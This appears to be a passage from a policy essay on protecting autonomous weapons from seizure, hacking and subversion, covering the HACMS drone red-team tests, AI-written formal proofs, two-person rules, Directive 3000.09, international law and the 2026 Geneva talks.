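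The researchers worked on ground vehicles too, but the aircraft are the best documented. The two aircraft were a commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly itself or carry a pilot. DARPA hired professional testers to attack both. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the managers' account of the rules. The testers knew everything about the system, including its design and source code, but could not touch the vehicle. The managers concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them on many vehicles at once.

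The testers first spent six weeks trying to break into the unmodified vehicles. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. This did not surprise Fisher and colleagues, since the manufacturer had probably cared more about making sure somebody could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out. According to Cofer and colleagues, the testers compromised the helicopter in less than an hour because of weaknesses in other companies' components.

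The researchers rewrote the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in the first version, and mathematically proved three things about it. The software is memory-safe, which rules out many common kinds of intrusion. It discards every message that is malformed or lacks authentication. It eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches it.

The researchers proved less about the helicopter. They verified the rules that determine which ground station may give it which orders, and proved correct the code that keeps it inside a set area and the code that detects whether it is on the ground. The computer that communicates with the outside world ran seL4, a verified kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program may do. The flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because of its particular hardware. The researchers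 accepted this because that computer had no direct contact with the outside.

After the first phase, the testers had another six weeks with the full source code and failed to break into the quadcopter. In the second phase, the researchers added an ordinary, unverified camera program to each aircraft, because real designers can rarely replace everything. seL4 kept this program in a separate compartment. DARPA then gave the testers full administrator control of that compartment, as if they had already broken in. In a test during flight, they destroyed the quadcopter's camera program, and the aircraft flew on unaffected. After six weeks, they had not got out of the compartment on either aircraft. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled with the new software.

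Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a test that showed why the compartments matter. A quadcopter had secure flight controls and an encrypted, authenticated link, but its camera ran ordinary commercial software. The testers got in through the camera, reached the drone's keys and took control. The authentication itself worked, but it could not protect a key that another program on the same computer could reach.

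The last phase dealt with attacks through insiders and suppliers. Two such attacks failed in demonstrations. In one, someone connected a rigged maintenance device to the helicopter. In the other, malicious code in the camera software was meant to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace.

The managers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left most physical attacks outside the proofs. They also decided early on to exclude many aspects of communications security. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the testers' own report, is therefore less positive than the managers' account. It credits the researchers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but states that weaknesses remained at the end. Some were in communications, and others arose because people misused the verification tools and believed they had stronger guarantees than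 they did.

The most telling weaknesses were in the specifications, which state what the software is supposed to do. The testers got an aircraft to leave its permitted area, and made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Such failures could happen even with a valid proof that the software met its specification. Cofer and colleagues write that the testers found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Both accounts can be true, because a program can follow its specification exactly when the specification itself is mistaken.

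DARPA says the tools have since passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that built seL4, says on its page *SMACCM* that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as the most impactful of its programmes from ten years before. It is not publicly known how many weapons in service use such software.

### From seL4 to the proofs of October 2026

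Little software has been proved correct, mainly because of the effort required. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years to design and write. Verifying it took another 20, of which the team spent 11 on the proof, which ran to about 480,000 lines, and nine on the tools they needed. Few people could do this work. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts in such methods at under 5,000 worldwide.

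AI has changed this very quickly. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*), about 375 times the length of the seL4 proof. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some bugs before it could complete the proofs.

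Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because writing a program and its proof together is much easier. Claude worked on existing libraries in compiled form, so that advice may no longer hold. This matters for weapons because their owners have a lot of old code and little wish to rewrite it.

Readers can rely on the proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, so if the AI writes nonsense, it only has to try again.

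Claude's result is still narrower than the seL4 team's proof that the kernel does everything its specification requires. Claude proved that the programs finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing their own built-in checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drones has a different kind of processor. Memory errors are a common way into a computer, so even the narrower result would prevent many intrusions.

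Others are extending the work to more common processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most laptops and servers, which control stations often use. If proofs keep getting cheaper, an army could reasonably demand them for the parts of a weapon that check commands, install updates and enforce limits.

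### What a proof does not cover

A proof depends on its assumptions and its specification. Researchers who tested compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor, found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs lay in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The verified part did extremely well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI can write the proofs, the hard part is deciding what to prove and modelling the world correctly. Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about the method, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

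Even with better specifications, software may respond correctly to false information if an attacker deceives the drone's sensors. A proof that an autopilot always corrects an unwanted climb would have held throughout the Texas spoofing test, even as the drone sank towards the ground in response to a climb that wasn't happening. Designers can prove that a drone compares its sensors with each other, but not that the sensor readings are true.

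**Learned models** raise a different problem, because nobody can write the specification. A rule such as "never write outside this block of memory" is easy to state in mathematics, but "never attack a civilian" is not, because no formula separates every image of a civilian from every image of a soldier. For some networks, researchers can prove that tiny changes to a particular picture will not alter the answer, which helps against certain tricks but does not show that the answer was right. Designers can, however, put verified code around the model, so that a drone that misidentifies a bus still cannot attack outside its permitted area.

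The proof would benefit someone with stolen credentials, because the HACMS quadcopter acts on every authenticated command that reaches it, including a thief's. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, even a deliberate crash, because they thought it a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate military user could do. They wrote that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. An owner could require two people to approve each attack, so that one stolen identity is not enough, and designers could prove that the weapon enforces this rule. That proof would not show whether the second person had looked at the target before approving the attack.

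## Organisational safeguards and law

The armed force, not the weapon's designer, controls the training, staffing and supervision that determine whether the second person looks at the target. It also decides who guards the depot, who may sign a software update and what a unit does in the first hour after a breach. Armies have applied such controls to rifles, missiles and nuclear warheads for decades but have little experience of applying them to autonomous weapons, so most of the evidence about how well the controls work comes from other fields.

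### Guards and inventories

Guards and regular inventories protect against seizure, because guards deter or delay thieves and inventories reveal a theft while the owner can still act. Both measures do less against subversion, because a drone with altered target data is still on its shelf during a count. An inventory would detect the change only if it included a check of each drone's software.

Poorly maintained security makes theft easy. In June 2017 thieves cut through the fence of a military base at Tancos, Portugal, where the cameras had not worked for about two years, and took grenades, anti-tank weapons and explosives. Staff can also lose track of weapons even where the rules are strictest. In August 2007 ground crews in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they were unarmed. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for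 about 36 hours.

Keeping track of weapons is harder in a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment that the United States had given Ukraine, a category that included shoulder-fired missiles and small attack drones. The inspector general did not investigate whether any of it had been stolen. Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. No army could track each of those to the front, though it could still count the ones in its rear depots.

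Guards also depend on a functioning army. The depots that the Taliban took over in 2021 had guards until the government collapsed. To protect against that kind of loss, the owner needs a plan to destroy or disable weapons before abandoning them, and enough time to carry it out.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together for any dangerous action. It is the main organisational defence against takeover by an insider, such as an officer who sends a fleet against personal enemies. American nuclear forces do not let anyone be alone with a warhead, and two officers must turn their keys together to launch a Minuteman missile.

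A calculation with invented figures shows how much the two-person rule could help. Suppose an armed force has 5,000 drone operators, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to misuse the weapons. If each can act alone, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 39 percent. If they work in 2,500 random pairs and both partners must be disloyal for misuse to occur, the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000. But if loyal partners approve one request in ten without checking it, the chance rises to about 5 percent.

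Organisations tend to adopt such rules after a disaster and may later relax or drop them. After a Germanwings co-pilot crashed his airliner in 2015, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed the recommendation a year later, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that opening the cockpit door more often created its own risks.

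Autonomy lowers the cost of a two-person rule, which requires two people to authorise a weapon's use. Adding a second person doubles the crew if each drone has its own operator, but adds only one salary per 100 drones if one operator directs that many. The rule is least practical for defence against incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to fire.

### Vetting and separation of duties

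Vetting means checking people's history, finances and loyalties before they get access to weapons, and again while they have it. It is meant to keep out anyone who might help with a theft, misuse a password or tamper with software.

Afghanistan provides a rough test of how well vetting prevents infiltration by an armed group. In 2012, Afghan soldiers and police killed about 60 members of the coalition forces working alongside them. Commanders thought the Taliban had planted or pressured only about a quarter of the attackers. Many others had personal grievances, which a background check may not reveal. The coalition tightened vetting and posted armed guards at joint activities, and deaths fell below 20 the next year. But coalition troops were also leaving and working less closely with Afghans, so vetting explains only part of the drop.

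Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For a weapon's software, one person might write an update, another review it and a third sign it. This defends against subversion, because a disloyal programmer would have to deceive or recruit the others.

The XZ Utils case shows what can happen when no second person is responsible for checking each release. XZ Utils is a free compression program that volunteers maintain and many Linux computers use. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of its lead volunteer and gained the power to publish releases. In early 2024 he published two that contained a back door. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found it by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. A second reviewer might have caught it earlier, though the code was well hidden. The attack required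 patience more than money, but Jia Tan's real identity remains unknown, so the case does not show whether a small group could have carried it out.

Separation of duties also depends on access limits and logs. The Army network prototype that an official rated "very high risk" in 2025 had neither, so its users could have done each other's jobs without being recorded.

### Security testing and breach drills

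Independent security testing before purchase addresses takeover and subversion. The testers should not work for the manufacturer, which has a reason to play down its mistakes, and the buyer should be willing to delay or refuse the purchase. GAO's review and DARPA's HACMS programme provide evidence that testing finds weaknesses, and this evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the other controls. The weaknesses still have to be fixed, however, and one programme in GAO's review had left most of its known problems unfixed.

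The 2027 budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons perform as expected against enemies who adapt. The bill would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could help investigators notice the same odd behaviour in several units, which might be the first sign of subversion.

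A breach drill prepares a unit to respond when prevention fails. The unit has to know who may ground a fleet, how to reach every crew without using a network the intruder may control, and how to replace the keys. It also has to warn other owners of the same weapon. Drills help most against takeover, because the owner may still be able to cut off the intruder's access. They help against seizure only if the weapon can receive a stop command or its authorisation expires.

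No public record shows how well any army would handle the capture of an autonomous fleet, but a civilian case gives some idea of the work involved. In 2017 hackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk recovered a vital set of network data only because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the program could reach it. Unlike a company, which can survive a ten-day halt, an army under attack might have to keep using weapons it no longer trusts.

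### Speed, price and numbers

Security testing becomes hard to afford mainly when weapons are updated often or come in many designs, not when they are ordered in large numbers. If an independent security test cost $1 million (an invented figure), it would add about $17 to the price of each of the 60,000 small drones that the Pentagon plans to buy. Repeating the test for a new update every week would cost about $870 per drone in a year, more than a typical small attack drone costs. Testing each of Ukraine's 550 models of ground robot once would cost $550 million. Automated tests and AI-written proofs could lower the cost, but somebody would still have to decide what to test and act on the results.

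American policy has pushed hard for speed. The newsletter *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025) describes three memos Hegseth issued in November 2025 to overhaul how the Pentagon buys weapons, sets requirements and sells arms to allies. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 gives it the mission of rapidly building cheap unmanned forces on a large scale. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the laws the command needs.

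President Trump's order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), was signed on 5 June. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to adapt commercial and open-source AI, but it also requires rigorous testing. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge. To enforce this, an agency would have to prevent suppliers from making secret changes, which are one route to subversion, and ensure that only the government, not the manufacturer, controls any remote stop command.

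A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause civilian deaths or friendly fire. He thought their aim might be to make host countries restrict American bases or flights. He was worried about states, but a non-state group could have the same motive.

CSIS argues for moving quickly because Russia is learning from every attack by its autonomous drones, so the United States also takes a risk by waiting. This is a serious point, because an army that loses a war may lose its arsenal too, as the Afghan army did. But it better supports testing weapons early in exercises, which CSIS also recommends, than issuing them before anyone has tried to break into them.

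### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline has since passed, so parts of the 2023 text may have changed.

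The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to provide safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity against two dangers, in proportion to the possible consequences of each. One is "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The other is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

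The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The newer wording is broader and covers subversion more clearly, because an intruder who changes a target list interferes with a weapon even though its owner still seems to control it. It also covers jamming, which is not capture.

The 2023 text requires repeated cyber testing regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. Changes made after the main operational tests need appropriate testing to ensure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon must also monitor for changes that could make a weapon easier to interfere with. Before a weapon is fielded, testers must show that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This is sensible, but an intruder could also exploit quick reprogramming, so the update system needs to be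 secure.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The officials check the plans for resisting interference before development and the finished protections before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks requiring a fast response, provided they target objects and not people.

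The review has two weaknesses as a defence against capture. First, the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need, which is when an army is most likely to buy drones in a hurry. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, deals with notification of such waivers, so lawmakers should at least learn of them. Second, the review is secretive, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the officials are. Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review by 2019, and called for more openness.

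CSIS argues that the Pentagon applies the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that commands them increasingly makes the decisions. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include that software. This would significantly improve protection against capture, because someone who broke into the command software could direct many weapons, even if each had passed its own review.

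The directive leaves storage, guards and vetting to other regulations. It also sets an acceptable level of risk instead of the lowest possible one, because a weapon that never attacked would be safe but have no military use.

### Whether international law requires states to secure their weapons

States agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2019. Under principle (f), which concerns capture, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. The principles are not legally binding, and a state could satisfy this one by considering the risks without acting on them. It also applies only when a state develops or acquires a weapon, not later while the weapon is in storage.

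Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to account for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and secure them so that non-state actors cannot obtain them. No treaty imposes a similar explicit duty for autonomous weapons. Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, as Kallenborn does, would not automatically bring them under the resolution, which covers only the three types it names.

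Legal scholars have asked whether more general rules imply such a duty. Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel (2025), in *Cybersecurity of weapon systems*, examine legal requirements and technical standards together. Walker-Munro, Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *Securing their swords*, ask whether states must protect the cybersecurity of their autonomous weapons. Several existing rules could support the argument for a duty.

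The most direct legal safeguard is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to assess whether using a new weapon would break international law. The law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. If outsiders could easily redirect a weapon, a reviewer might reasonably conclude that its owner could not reliably aim it either. But reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use, which does not include theft. Some states, including the United States, have not ratified the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* notes that it is therefore unsettled whether the duty to review weapons binds all states as customary law. The Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

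Another rule requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when they choose how to attack. A commander who launched a fleet despite clear signs of a breach would have trouble defending that decision. But the rule governs military operations, so it has little bearing on how weapons are stored in peacetime. States have also promised to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions in all circumstances. This could include keeping weapons away from people who will commit atrocities with them, but the phrase is too general to determine which locks or passwords a state must use.

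The case for a legal duty is strongest when a state uses a weapon it knows is insecure, and much weaker when someone steals a weapon and uses it in another country years later. A court could decide differently, but a state that leaves its drones badly protected today breaks no explicit international rule.

Technical standards are more specific, but each state sets its own. The American directive refers to a military standard for system safety and to Pentagon instructions on cybersecurity and cyber testing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) also ordered that national security systems meet at least the same security requirements as other federal systems. By law, national security systems include computers that are an integral part of a weapon. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a Leiden University thesis, argues for common international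 standards on the grounds that states otherwise have an incentive to buy and connect weapons quickly, without proper security policies. Common standards would also help buyers compare products, but if everyone implemented a standard with the same code, this could create a new shared weakness.

### Export controls

Export controls affect capture indirectly, by limiting which states hold the weapons. A government can refuse to sell to an army that is likely to lose its depots, or require the buyer to guard the weapons, allow inspections and not resell them. Philip Chertoff's 2018 GCSP paper proposed controlling autonomous weapons through the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. He was concerned that diplomats had concentrated on how states would use the weapons and paid too little attention to terrorists acquiring them.

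The arrangement already covers military drones and some civilian ones with long endurance. Its members could extend it to autonomous targeting software or the secure equipment that issues authorisation codes. But they decide by consensus, each government applies the rules itself, and important drone makers such as China and Iran are not members.

Civilian parts are harder to control. A missile needs components that few companies make, but an autonomous drone can use motors, cameras and computers from ordinary products, as the Zaporizhzhia drones did. Iranian attack drones that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2022 contained many American parts, despite decades of sanctions on Iran. A government that restricted every small computer able to run image-recognition software would also restrict tools for farms, factories and universities.

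Software is even harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can send it abroad. Export controls are therefore better at keeping large, finished weapons out of badly guarded arsenals than at stopping a group from building small ones. Keeping finished weapons out of such arsenals matters more for preventing capture, which depends on there being a working weapon to steal.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

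From 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

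The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the resistance of the United States, China and Russia comes from a wish to preserve flexibility and a military advantage.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave up more and more of their text during the final night of negotiations. They had begun with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was for an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to those words and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the text said that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

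The convention's expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the result will be binding only after the group has finished drafting. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold thinks that states wanting such rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. He seems right to be pessimistic about a strong treaty, because the same two governments can also block the next decision.

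The mandate leaves the instrument's content largely open, so it neither requires nor excludes rules against capture. Jurist and Løvold describe a dispute over legal force and whether the existing laws of war are enough, not over theft or hacking. Principle (f) would be an obvious starting point for rules against capture, which might be easier to agree on than limits on use because no government wants to lose its weapons to terrorists.

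The convention's amended protocol on landmines, from 1996, is a binding precedent. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to it, so they have already accepted a technical limit on how long a weapon stays dangerous after it leaves its owner's control. An expiry date for autonomous weapons would be a similar rule, although states might resist it more for weapons they intend to store for years.

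### Treaties and the groups that ignore them

A common objection to a treaty is that terrorists will not obey it. The law of war does bind armed groups fighting in a civil war, but a group that plans to massacre civilians has already decided to break it. The objection is convincing for weapons that groups build themselves. No treaty would have prevented the Islamic State from dropping bombs from shop-bought drones.

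A treaty could still reduce the number of weapons available to capture, as the ban on chemical weapons did in Syria. Syria joined the ban in 2013 under threat of American attack, and the last of its declared chemicals, about 1,300 tonnes in total, left the country in June 2014. Over the next two months, the Islamic State overran several Syrian army bases, but it could no longer seize those chemicals. The protection was incomplete, because Syria had hidden part of its stock and the Islamic State made crude mustard gas of its own. But the group never had anything like the quantity that Syria had given up.

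The same reasoning applies to drones if Lyammouri and Milnes are right that armed groups in the Sahel lack machines rather than skill. Such groups can convert a few dozen civilian drones regardless of the law. They could get thousands of finished autonomous weapons only from a state, by gift, purchase or capture. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which Stop Killer Robots wants, would remove the kind most dangerous to a crowd. Radar-hunting munitions could remain legal without adding much to the danger.

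A treaty on autonomous weapons only works if the states that have the weapons join. The United States and Russia, which have some of the largest drone programmes, were the main opponents in Geneva. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. States that joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines have destroyed more than 55 million of them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia began to withdraw.

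A treaty without the major powers might still reduce the risk of capture more than its members' share of the world's weapons suggests. The arsenals that armed groups have looted on a large scale, such as those in Libya and Afghanistan, belonged to weak states that had imported most of their equipment. If states like these agreed not to buy autonomous weapons aimed at people, fewer of these weapons would end up where guards and inventories are least reliable. But governments facing an insurgency may be the least willing to agree, because cheap autonomous weapons would appeal most to an army short of trained soldiers.
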